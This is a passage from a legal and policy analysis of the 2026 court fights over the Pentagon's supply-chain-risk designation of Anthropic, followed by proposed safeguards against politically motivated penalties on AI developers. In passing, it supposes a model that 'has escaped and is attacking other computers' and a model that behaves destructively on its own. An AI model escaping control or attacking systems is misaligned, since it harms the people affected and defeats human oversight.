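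Lin found that Amodei's public statements about AI in war and surveillance were protected speech on a matter of public concern, even though they arose from a contract negotiation. The government did not dispute that its response would deter others. She relied on the officials' own words and the timing as evidence of motive. Nobody in the department had recorded any distrust of Anthropic until the dispute reached the press, and the ban came the day after Amodei publicly refused the department's terms.

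The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this, partly because the department had worked with the same usage limits for two years and had praised the company throughout. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Lin reasoned that signing the contract would not have removed this danger, so the refusal to sign could not explain the penalty.

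That last argument is weaker than it looks. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic unless it accepted the clause, which suggests that signing would have ended the matter. This ultimatum is probably the best evidence for the government's claim that the refusal triggered the designation. It doesn't clear the government completely, because the press had already covered the dispute for weeks, and because a threat that a supplier can end by signing looks more like a bargaining tool than a response to sabotage. Lin's argument about the breadth of the penalties is stronger, because a refused contract term cannot explain that breadth.

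She also had to explain how Anthropic's case differed from one that the government had won in the federal appeals court above hers. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), unions challenged an executive order that restricted collective bargaining on national security grounds. Officials had made hostile remarks about the unions in talking points released with the order, but the order itself contained no such language, and the court found that the president would have issued it anyway. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the official acts. The comparison suggests that a more careful official with the same grudge could keep it out of the documents that judges examine most closely.

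The Constitution guarantees a company notice and a hearing only if the government takes away something the law protects. Damage to a reputation counts only if the government also removes a legal right or status. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court ruled for a woman whose local police chief had posted her name as an excessive drinker, because the posting also barred shops from selling her alcohol. Judge Lin found that the government had labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

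She then weighed the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act without warning. The memorandum's error about delivered models showed that the risk of a mistake was high. The government showed no urgency that would justify acting without warning.

Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the Washington appeals court had decided nine days earlier. The department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a list of "Chinese military companies". The judges held that the department should first have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company reply. Lin saw no good reason to give an American company fewer protections. Hesai's victory was limited, though, because the court sent the decision back to the department without removing the label.

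**Section 3252.** This statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read it as a law about hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required:

- Hegseth stated that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
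- He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of alternatives.
- The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

Michael said a reorganisation had moved AI risk assessments to his office. That may be true, but the department had not changed the regulation. The mistake also mattered in practice, because an intelligence official who had no part in the negotiation would have had less reason to confuse a difficult supplier with a dangerous one.

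Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that President Trump had no constitutional power to order the government-wide ban, because the company had cited the purchasing statutes only in passing and a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She also rejected its claim that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had issued unauthorised orders, because they had taken only interim steps. The Federal Reserve Board and three other bodies won on every claim because they had not carried out the ban.

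The defeat on presidential power could matter in later cases. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out the ban because it was retaliatory and came without notice, but she did not hold that a president could never issue such a ban. Under her ruling, a future ban on all federal purchasing from a developer would be harder to challenge if the president gave a neutral reason and allowed the developer to reply.

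Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and the boycott, and barred the agencies responsible from enforcing the ban. The Northern District of California order does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The Pentagon can still end its contracts by lawful means, choose another supplier and refuse to sign any agreement that limits how it uses AI.

### The appeals court's ruling

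Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the Washington appeals court's opinion of 25 September, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They considered only the exclusion under section 4713. Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into the model, on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, and on the dispute over its use in a military operation abroad.

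Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate", the last item in section 4713's list of risks, takes its meaning from the items before it, such as sabotage, and so requires bad intent. Katsas gave "manipulate" the neutral dictionary sense of "arrange, operate, or control", according to the rehearing petition quoted by The Vanguard USA.

On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this a "certainty", not just a risk. He also wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he thought they made no difference.

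The text partly supports him. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and another, extracting data, does not require malice. In 2018 it also wrote "any person" where the older defence statute uses "adversary". But if every deliberate design choice is manipulation, the rest of the list is almost unnecessary, because anyone who sabotages a product or adds a malicious function also manipulates it. Kevin Frazier objects to the court's reliance on a dictionary and argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

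Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, also thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. MeriTalk quotes her as writing that she could not agree this was "the scenario the Congress had in mind". She thought Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Her reading is probably closer to what Congress intended, although the majority's is defensible on the words alone. Her reading would also have let the court decide for Anthropic without ruling on Hegseth's motives.

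**Notice.** On 3 March, Hegseth found that the matter was too urgent for the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. Anthropic received a notice the next day but did not see the determination until 19 March, according to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026). Katsas held that the department had told the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

Anthropic asked the department to reconsider, and the court's docket shows that the department had answered by 4 June, three months after the notice. A second petition soon joined the first. The department was reviewing its own decision while already removing the product, so the review was much less useful to the company than a hearing beforehand would have been. The majority still treated the lack of an earlier hearing as harmless.

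**Speech.** Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported more regulation of AI. He had good grounds for treating the refusal itself as something other than speech. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a March post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, had argued that declining to allow a use of a product, even on principle, is not speech. The post acknowledged that an AI model might be different from an ordinary machine, because its makers build it partly out of expression.

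However, Anthropic also complained that officials had punished what it said about the refusal. The government can most easily rule out Anthropic's general support for regulation as a motive, since the company had expressed it for years without penalty. Amodei's public criticism of the department's position during the talks is much harder to rule out, because Michael had listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that increased the risk.

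At the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas suggested setting this evidence aside ("Forget about all the crazy rhetoric") because the department would still be worried that the model was unpredictable. This is a fair test of whether the government would have acted anyway, but the same worry applies to every developer's model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the real issue was trust, and pointed to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations. If part of that hostility was public criticism, it is very hard to separate distrust of the company from punishment of its speech.

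### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin | The Washington majority |
|---|---|---|
| Acts under review | The president's ban, Hegseth's post and boycott, and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion from the department's supply chain |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary acting covertly | Any person, whatever the motive |
| Claude's trained refusals | No evidence of sabotage | Manipulation of the product |
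| The dropped claim about access | A sign of pretext | Not needed for the result |
| Notice after the decision | Too late without a real emergency | Sufficient |
| Skipped procedures | Could have changed the decision | Harmless |
| Reason for the penalties | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

The wording of the two statutes explains why the courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk. RedState reports that the majority saw no conflict, since only section 3252 requires an adversary. The wording also explains why the dropped claim about access mattered so much in California, where the government had little other evidence that Anthropic might sabotage anything. In Washington, the government did not need such evidence because training the model was enough.

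The courts contradict each other about why Hegseth excluded Claude from military work, and different wording can't explain the disagreement. He signed both determinations on the same day, after the same negotiation. Saying that he had a business reason for the exclusion, and that the wider ban and the boycott were punishment, doesn't fully reconcile the rulings. That account fits Lin's view that the department may choose its own suppliers, but she also found that the section 3252 designation was retaliation, although it was about as narrow as the exclusion the other court upheld.

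The evidence before them may partly explain this. Lin let Anthropic use material from outside the department's official file, including Michael's email of 4 March saying a deal was "very close", because the file already contained signs of bad faith. But she stressed that she would have reached the same result on the designation without the email.

Deference probably explains more. On 8 April, the Washington judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they heard the case, because they did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. They already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision in that order, which the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. Even Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic, took part in the order. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao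 questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Lin also accepted that she owed the government deference on security, but she insisted that it first give some concrete reason to suspect sabotage, and she found none. A judge who starts instead by asking whether the secretary's worry was reasonable can read the same memorandum and reach a different result. Neither approach is obviously wrong. Too much deference protects a pretext, but a judge without military expertise who defers too little ends up deciding which risks an army must accept.

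For now, both rulings apply. Contractors have to keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Lin's order prevents the department from punishing them for using Claude elsewhere and lets most civilian agencies buy it again. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, calls the Washington ruling "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of more uncertainty for contractors.

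### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three Washington judges, or all the court's active judges, to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA, the company argues that the majority read the statute too broadly, let Hegseth avoid the notice rules, contradicted the court's own earlier decisions on due process and overlooked plain evidence of retaliation.

The third argument may be the strongest. The same court's recent decision in *Hesai* gave a foreign company the advance notice that Anthropic did not get. The government can reply that Congress expressly allowed delayed notice in section 4713 and that Hegseth made the urgency finding it requires. But a statute cannot reduce what the Constitution guarantees, so the full court would still have to ask whether the urgency was real.

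The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, as Foretek reported. The court had apparently not granted or refused one by early December.

### How long the courts took

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the posts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 |
| 5 March | The department orders removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days | 6 |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in both courts | 10 |
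| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her | 27 |
| 2 April | Her order takes effect | 34 |
| 8 April | The Washington court refuses to suspend the other designation | 40 |
| 27 August | Lin's final judgment | 181 |
| 1 September | The 180 days for removal run out | 186 |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules | 210 |

Lin's final judgment came 181 days after the posts, on the last day of the six months that Hegseth had allowed for the transition and five days before the department's deadline for removing Claude. If Anthropic had won in Washington in September, the win would have come more than three weeks after that deadline.

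Both courts were fast by American standards, and the Washington judges had expedited the case. Lin's temporary order helped Anthropic much more than her final judgment did, because it stopped the boycott within five weeks. But it could not block the section 4713 designation, and the department went on removing Claude. An official who uses two statutes can therefore lose quickly under one and still get most of what he wanted.

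A shorter penalty could end before any judge acts. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days in June, while Lin took 27 days to issue her first order. Lin declared that the government had acted unlawfully and ordered it to stop, but she awarded Anthropic no damages for the customers it had lost.

### The European test of ulterior purpose

The European Convention on Human Rights addresses pretext directly. It lets member governments restrict certain rights for listed reasons, such as public safety or the investigation of crime, but Article 18 forbids them to use those restrictions for any other purpose. The United States is not a party, but the European Court of Human Rights has had to weigh governments' mixed motives in a way that American courts mostly avoid.

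In *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), the evidence of a pretext was unusually clear. Vladimir Gusinskiy owned NTV, a television channel that criticised the Kremlin. In June 2000, prosecutors jailed him for three days in a fraud case. The following month he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, and Russia's acting press minister signed an annex that linked the sale to dropping the charges. The court accepted that investigators had reason to suspect Gusinskiy of a crime. It still found a violation of Article 18, because a state may not use criminal proceedings and detention to bargain over a business deal.

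Officials rarely put an improper motive in writing. *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) concerned a former prime minister whom prosecutors detained after his party lost power. He said they had him brought from his cell one night in December 2013 and pressed him for information about the former president's bank accounts and another politician's death. The European Court of Human Rights held that a restriction with both a proper and an improper purpose violates Article 18 only if the improper one is predominant, and that the predominant purpose can change over time. The original arrest was mainly a genuine criminal matter, but the court found that by December the detention had become mainly a way to extract information.

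This test can produce a different result from the American one. If an official has a security worry serious enough to justify a ban by itself, but an even stronger wish to punish a critic, an American court should rule for the government because the ban would have happened anyway. The European court could find a violation because the wish to punish was predominant. If security is the official's main concern but he would not have acted without the grudge, the company should win in an American court, while a claim under Article 18 should fail.

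The idea that a purpose can change would apply well to a supply chain designation. Even if the department excluded Claude in March because of the refused contract term, a judge could ask months later, once other agencies were using Anthropic's newer models, whether that was still the main reason. Section 4713 requires a yearly review of each exclusion, but the head of the excluding agency conducts it.

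The European test is not clearly better at finding hidden motives. In *Merabishvili*, seventeen judges studied the same evidence and split nine to eight. Companies have also struggled to use Article 18. In 2011, the court found that Russia had violated the oil company Yukos's rights in several ways, but rejected the company's claim that the tax case was a disguised attempt to destroy it.

European judgments also come much later than the American ones did. Merabishvili waited four and a half years after his arrest, and Gusinskiy almost four. By the time Gusinskiy won, Gazprom had controlled NTV for three years.

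## Which legal safeguards would prevent political misuse

Courts often rule too late to save a company's business, and they defer to officials on security. The most useful safeguards therefore take effect before a penalty does, or suspend it while a judge decides. Congress considered several in 2026. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, offered the most detailed one in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) listed it in a package of amendments grouped for a single vote. The amendment would rewrite section 3252, the older of the two supply chain statutes used against Anthropic.

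### A definition that requires hostile intent

A law could limit the definition of supply chain risk to threats from people who intend to harm the government. Officials would then have to identify who might do the harm and why they suspect them. Section 3252 comes close to this because it requires an "adversary". The appeals court in Washington reads Section 4713, the 2018 statute, as having no such requirement. CCIA reports that the majority read "deny", one of the harms in the definition, as meaning only "to decline to grant or allow". Under that reading, a supplier that openly declines to offer a feature can meet the definition. Judge Henderson, in dissent, would have limited the definition to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

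Her version would probably have prevented the designation that is still in force, since the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. It would not have affected the June export controls, which rested on another law.

The main drawback of requiring intent is that it is hard to prove in time. A supplier planning sabotage will hide it, and a harmless company may be controlled by a hostile government. A workable definition would cover anyone who controls the supplier and would require reasonable grounds for suspicion, not proof. It would still miss a model that behaves destructively by itself, but an agency can stop using such a model without calling its maker a security threat. Whitesides' amendment does not change the definitions in either statute.

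### Notice, a written finding and the right to refuse terms

Under the amendment, the Defense Department would have to tell an American supplier that it was considering an exclusion, explain why, and give the supplier thirty days to reply. It could withhold facts whose disclosure would harm security, but it would still have to provide an unclassified summary detailed enough for the supplier to answer.

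A thirty-day delay would have barely affected the department in 2026, because it planned to keep using Claude for six months anyway. But thirty days could be far too long in a real emergency. A supplier caught planting malicious code could use that time to destroy the evidence, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies.

The exception for urgent cases is also the easiest part to abuse. Section 4713 already gives suppliers thirty days to respond to a notice of exclusion, and Hegseth avoided the wait by finding that the matter was urgent. Whitesides' exception is narrower because it requires an "imminent national security threat", and within three days the department must explain the threat to Congress and send the supplier the delayed notice. But the official who excludes the supplier also decides whether the threat is imminent, and the exclusion has no end date. An urgent exclusion could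 still take effect on the first day, but it would be better if it lapsed after, say, thirty days unless the agency had read the supplier's reply and confirmed its decision.

Both statutes already require a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*, the department's letters covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. Whitesides would require the official to list the evidence, the options considered and the reasons for rejecting them. The agency's chief acquisition officer, or someone in a similar role, would also have to give a written recommendation.

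An official can fill in such a document dishonestly, but a judge can test a specific claim, such as that a new purchasing clause would not have worked, much more easily than a bare statement that nothing milder was available. The document would add only a short delay, since Michael produced his risk memorandum in one business day. Requiring someone outside the contract negotiations to write the risk assessment would have been just as useful in Anthropic's case, but the amendment does not do this.

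Its most important clause forbids the department to exclude a supplier for refusing to waive a contract term or to accept terms that a federal official proposed. The department could still buy from someone else. In Washington, the government won by showing that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Under this clause, the same argument would have shown that the exclusion was unlawful. The ban still applies under the exception for imminent threats.

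The department could object that a dangerous supplier might start a dispute over terms to protect itself from exclusion. The department would then need evidence of the danger that is independent of the dispute, which seems fair.

The larger problem is that the amendment would fix only section 3252, the statute under which Anthropic won, and would not change the statute under which it lost.

Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, another California Democrat, planned to amend the Defense Production Act to stop any federal agency from punishing AI companies over disputes. The measure would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One objection was that Congress had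 not yet worked out its approach to AI.

### Keeping public advocacy out of the evidence

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act forbids treating an American as a foreign agent "solely" because of activities the First Amendment protects. A similar rule for emergency powers over AI developers could stop officials from citing a company's political views as evidence that its product is dangerous.

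The word "solely" makes the surveillance rule weak, because an official can always add another reason. A stricter rule would bar officials from citing a company's public statements unless the company was describing how its product behaves or threatening to interfere with a government system. Officials could still have cited Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but not Anthropic's conduct in the press. They also could not have cited the "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" that Hegseth complained of, phrases MeriTalk quotes from the former officials' brief.

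A rule against citing a company's opinions on AI policy as grounds for disconnecting its software would hardly hinder an emergency response, since those opinions are seldom relevant to the decision. An official could still hold a grudge and leave it out of the memorandum, but the rule would give the agency's own lawyers a clear reason to strike out a paragraph that cited such opinions, and possibly to ask what evidence was left. Whitesides' amendment has no such rule.

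### A ban on secondary boycotts

The government conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's boycott, but contractors do not want to risk a legal dispute with their largest customer. Congress would therefore need to protect contractors as well as forbid such boycotts. It could provide that no agency may penalise a contractor for using a product outside its government work.

The contractors' first reactions suggest that clear limits help. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin promised to follow "the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look for other AI suppliers. Three weeks before a judge blocked the boycott, Microsoft's lawyers concluded from the rule that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Microsoft also had much more to lose than Lockheed Martin by cutting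 ties, which may partly explain its decision.

The contractor in the earlier example has $1 billion a year at stake. If legal protection cut its chance of losing that business from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, its expected loss would fall from $10 million to $1 million a year, and many more contractors would find it worth keeping the product.

This safeguard would have a drawback if a product really was dangerous to everyone. The government barred the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from federal systems in 2017, but did not ban its sale to the American public until 2024, under a separate power over technology linked to foreign adversaries. That power does not cover a purely American supplier, so the government would have to issue a public warning or get a new law passed, and a warning could be too slow if contractors ignored it.

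### Published criteria for every developer

Published criteria would specify the capabilities or events required before the government could restrict an AI model. If officials restricted one model, they would have to explain why they had not restricted others that met the same criteria.

This would have been most useful in June 2026, when it would have required the government to answer Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The government might have had a good answer, given how capable the underlying model was. The criteria would more likely have delayed the order than prevented it. OpenAI could also have checked the government's request against them before holding back GPT-5.6.

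Developers could design their models to stay just below a published threshold. To make this harder, the government could publish the standard but keep its test questions secret. Nobody can list every danger in advance, so the government could have a separate power to issue an order lasting a few days for unforeseen dangers.

The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order used a published threshold that applied to every developer, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act lists the incidents that would allow a shutdown. But the Trump administration's framework of August 2026 remains secret. Even when criteria are published, an official can write a general rule that in practice covers only one company, and this is hard to prevent in an industry this small.

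### Automatic expiry and the record of three emergency laws

An emergency power that lasts until someone ends it favours the official who holds it. If the power instead expires unless the legislature renews it, the official must win the legislature's support to keep it. The United States, Canada and Britain have tried different rules for ending emergency powers.

| | United States: National Emergencies Act | Canada: Emergencies Act | Britain: Civil Contingencies Act |
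|---|---|---|---|
| Normal duration | One year, renewable by presidential notice | 30 days for a public order emergency, renewable | 30 days for each set of regulations, which ministers can make again |
| Legislature's role | Must pass a law to end it, over a veto if necessary | Both houses vote on whether to confirm it | Regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them unless both houses approve |
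| Required inquiry afterwards | None | Yes | None |
| Compensation | Depends on the power used | Reasonable compensation for losses | Regulations can take property with or without payment |
| Use | About fifty emergencies in force | Once, in 2022 | Emergency powers never used |

Nearly half of the fifty or so national emergencies in effect in the United States are more than ten years old. Most support sanctions on foreign governments or groups, so their age alone is not evidence of abuse, but it does show that yearly renewal is a very weak check.

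In 2019, Congress tried to end a national emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, which Congress had declined to fund in full. The House passed a resolution to end it by 245 votes to 182, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds required. Congress passed a second resolution in September. Trump vetoed that too, the Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override also fell short, and the emergency continued.

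Congress ended the coronavirus emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution. A majority friendly to the president can also easily avoid the fast-track procedure. In March 2025, House Republicans adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for a resolution against one of Trump's tariff emergencies, so the deadline for a vote could not arrive.

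Justin Trudeau's government in Canada declared a public order emergency on 14 February 2022, after truckers and others protesting against pandemic rules had occupied central Ottawa for more than two weeks. An order the next day required banks to freeze accounts without a court order if the holders were involved in the blockades, and protected the banks from lawsuits for complying. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly 8 million Canadian dollars. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151, and the government ended it on 23 February, before the Senate had voted.

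The Act then required a public inquiry, where Trudeau had to testify about his decision. In February 2023 the commissioner, Justice Paul Rouleau, found that the government had met the legal threshold, though he did not think the factual basis was overwhelming. He criticised the lack of a proper way for people to get their accounts unfrozen.

In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of Canada's Federal Court ruled that the government's emergency declaration was unreasonable and that the economic measures had violated the Canadian Charter of Rights. The Emergencies Act allows an emergency only if no other law can deal with the situation, and police had cleared the blockade of a major border bridge at Windsor the day before the declaration. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

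The Canadian safeguards worked unevenly. The requirement for milder measures was specific enough for judges to enforce, and the inquiry forced ministers to explain themselves while voters still remembered the protests. But neither protected anyone whose account was frozen, because the freeze ended within days and the first judgment took almost two years. An AI developer subject to a similar order would have the same problem.

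Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has the tightest limits of the three laws. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if existing law is inadequate or too slow. Parliament can amend the regulations, and judges can strike them down for violating human rights.

No government has used these powers. During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers relied instead on a new Coronavirus Act and an older public health law, which they used to make many lockdown rules that took effect before Parliament had debated them. A strict emergency law may therefore offer little protection if officials can reach the same result through looser means, which for AI might be an export control letter.

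The best-known proposal for reforming US emergency powers is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Republican Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019. It would end a national emergency after thirty days unless Congress approved it, and an approved emergency would need a new vote each year. Committees in both chambers backed similar bills in 2024 with broad bipartisan support, but none has become law. These bills generally exempt emergencies that support only economic sanctions, so most existing emergencies would continue.

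This reform would not have affected anything the government did to Anthropic, because none of it required a declared emergency. The reform would matter more if Congress also passed the pending DPA Modernization Act, which would limit compulsory priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. A president could then force a developer to serve the military first in a new emergency, but would usually need Congress's support to continue after a month. However, Congress might fail to renew a power the country still needed, because of a party quarrel or because members could not meet. A guaranteed vote would reduce that risk.

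Legislative approval suits general powers better than penalties against one company. If Congress named a company that had criticized the government and voted to keep it excluded, the company could argue that the vote was a punishment without trial, which the Constitution forbids. A court or an independent panel could more safely decide whether to renew a designation.

### Court review that can suspend a penalty

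Federal purchasing law already has a way to pause a decision. A company that loses a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, an audit agency that works for Congress. If the company protests promptly, the purchasing agency must normally pause the contract for up to 100 days while the office considers the case. The agency can go ahead if it finds urgent and compelling reasons. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary block such protests.

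Congress could apply the same idea to supply chain exclusions. A challenge would suspend the exclusion unless the government quickly persuaded a judge that waiting was dangerous. Anthropic's customers might then have had an answer in March, when the company sued, instead of in September. Courts can move faster when they have to. The Supreme Court ruled on the law to ban TikTok thirty days after agreeing to hear the case.

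Automatically pausing an order until a court reviews it would be reckless in some cases. If a model has escaped and is attacking other computers, a shutdown has to take effect immediately, and a judge can review it only afterwards. The pause should therefore depend on the penalty. An exclusion with a six-month phase-out can wait for a hearing. The June export controls fall between these cases, because a pause would have left Fable 5 on sale despite a known method of getting past its safeguards. For those controls, Congress would first have to restore ordinary court review, which the 2018 export law removed. With a pause, judges might still defer to the government, but they would rule before the order did most of its damage.

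### Compensation and damages

A company that wins a retaliation case against the federal government usually gets an order stopping the retaliation but no money for the customers it lost, so an official can still do the intended harm even if the court rules against the government. The Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue individual federal officials for damages over retaliation against speech.

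Congress could let a company recover its losses when a court finds that officials punished it for its speech. The government should pay rather than the officials themselves, since few of them could afford the damages and the fear of bankruptcy would discourage honest ones from acting in a crisis. But a central federal fund pays most judgments, so a judgment might have little effect on the agency responsible. A 2002 law requires agencies to repay the fund from their own budgets in cases of discrimination and retaliation against federal employees. Congress could extend that requirement to cases brought by companies.

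The loss would be difficult to calculate, and Anthropic's own estimates varied widely. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, found that the government's actions made contractors cautious but led to a surge in public use of Claude. The government would say that the company had gained from the publicity.

Damages would be least likely to deter an official who cares more about hurting a critic than about his agency's budget. They would still help a small developer survive until it won its case, especially if a court could order part of the payment early.

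### Technical assessment outside the dispute

Some of the government's claims about Anthropic were questions of fact that were easy to check. Within days, an engineer with access to the department's systems could probably have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's control over delivered models. Independent testers could also have compared Fable 5 with rival models in June. They could not have settled whether Anthropic might deliberately weaken a future model, because that requires a judgement about people.

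The testers should not work for anyone in the dispute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the right skills, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls. Raul quotes a March 2026 framework in which the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier AI. That would help the agencies make better decisions, but the expertise would belong to the side making the accusation.

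Putting the testers on a board with fixed terms may not protect them from dismissal. In 2025, President Trump removed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and whose members also serve fixed terms. The Government Accountability Office would be a better place for the testers because the president cannot dismiss its head. It would have to hire AI specialists and obtain security clearances for them, and many of them would have worked for a developer or hope to. In an emergency, the government could issue the order first and require the assessment afterward, within perhaps two weeks.

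### Limits on what the government does with AI

All of these safeguards protect developers, but they would not protect the public from a developer that willingly helped the government watch its critics. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would turn limits much like Anthropic's into law. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to track Americans within the United States, map their contacts, give them threat scores or put them on watchlists. It makes exceptions, for example to protect a base from a specific and credible threat. It would also forbid the department to buy data mainly to get around legal limits on collecting it.

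The bill would ban autonomous weapons but allow several defensive systems, such as supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed ships from fast attacks. An under secretary or more senior official would have to approve each high-consequence use in writing. Congress would normally get fifteen days' notice before the first deployment. In extraordinary circumstances, notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation.

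Unlike a contract, these rules would bind the department whichever company it bought from. But they cover only that department, and the earlier examples of AI used to examine people's social media came from the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department. Michael could also object again that nobody can list every future need in advance. For example, a weapon defending a city from missiles might not fit an exception written for bases and ships. Congress can amend a statute, however, and can do so more openly than a supplier can change its terms.

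### Prospects in Congress

Whitesides' amendment depends on the annual defence bill. His committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12, and the full House passed it by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate version stalled after a procedural vote failed, and negotiators have been working on a compromise. It is unclear whether the compromise still includes the amendment. Field (2026) sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, which suggests some support in Congress for limits.

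On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a large package that could include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the text might appear that weekend. In Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expected a defence bill to pass, but probably without many of the House's partisan provisions.

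Any bill that fails to pass by 3 January 2027 will expire, and Democrats will then control both chambers. This makes new safeguards more likely but not certain. On the results available in mid-November, Democrats and their allies would hold at least 255 House seats and 55 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would still need 35 Republicans in the House and twelve in the Senate to override a veto. A safeguard has better odds inside a defence bill than on its own, because vetoing the bill would also hold up military policy. Trump still vetoed the defence bill for 2021, and Congress overrode him.

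### The executive that ignores the rules

A president who is willing to invent a security threat may also be willing to break a law against inventing one. The warrantless wiretapping after September 11 supports this objection to legal safeguards, and in Turkey, judges approved the takeovers of companies critical of the government.

The same wiretapping programme also shows why rules can matter. After senior Justice Department officials refused in March 2004 to certify parts of it as lawful and prepared to resign, President Bush changed it. Qwest, a large telephone company, reportedly refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order. People are more likely to refuse if the law is clear and they could be held responsible.

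Without a clear rule, most people seem to comply, as federal agencies did after President Trump's post about Anthropic. If the law required a signed finding first, a purchasing officer could refuse to act on the post because the finding was missing, without accusing the president of bad faith. The president might replace the officer, but that would take time and attract attention.

Rules protect people less when they expect to be punished for relying on them, as the law firms that settled in 2025 did. Immunity weakens the rules too. Canada's banks had little reason to question the order to freeze accounts because it protected them from lawsuits, and in 2008 Congress shielded the telephone companies that had helped with the wiretapping. A law against secondary boycotts would therefore be stronger if contractors that cut off a supplier without a signed finding could not use an official's order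 as a defence when the supplier sued them for breach of contract.
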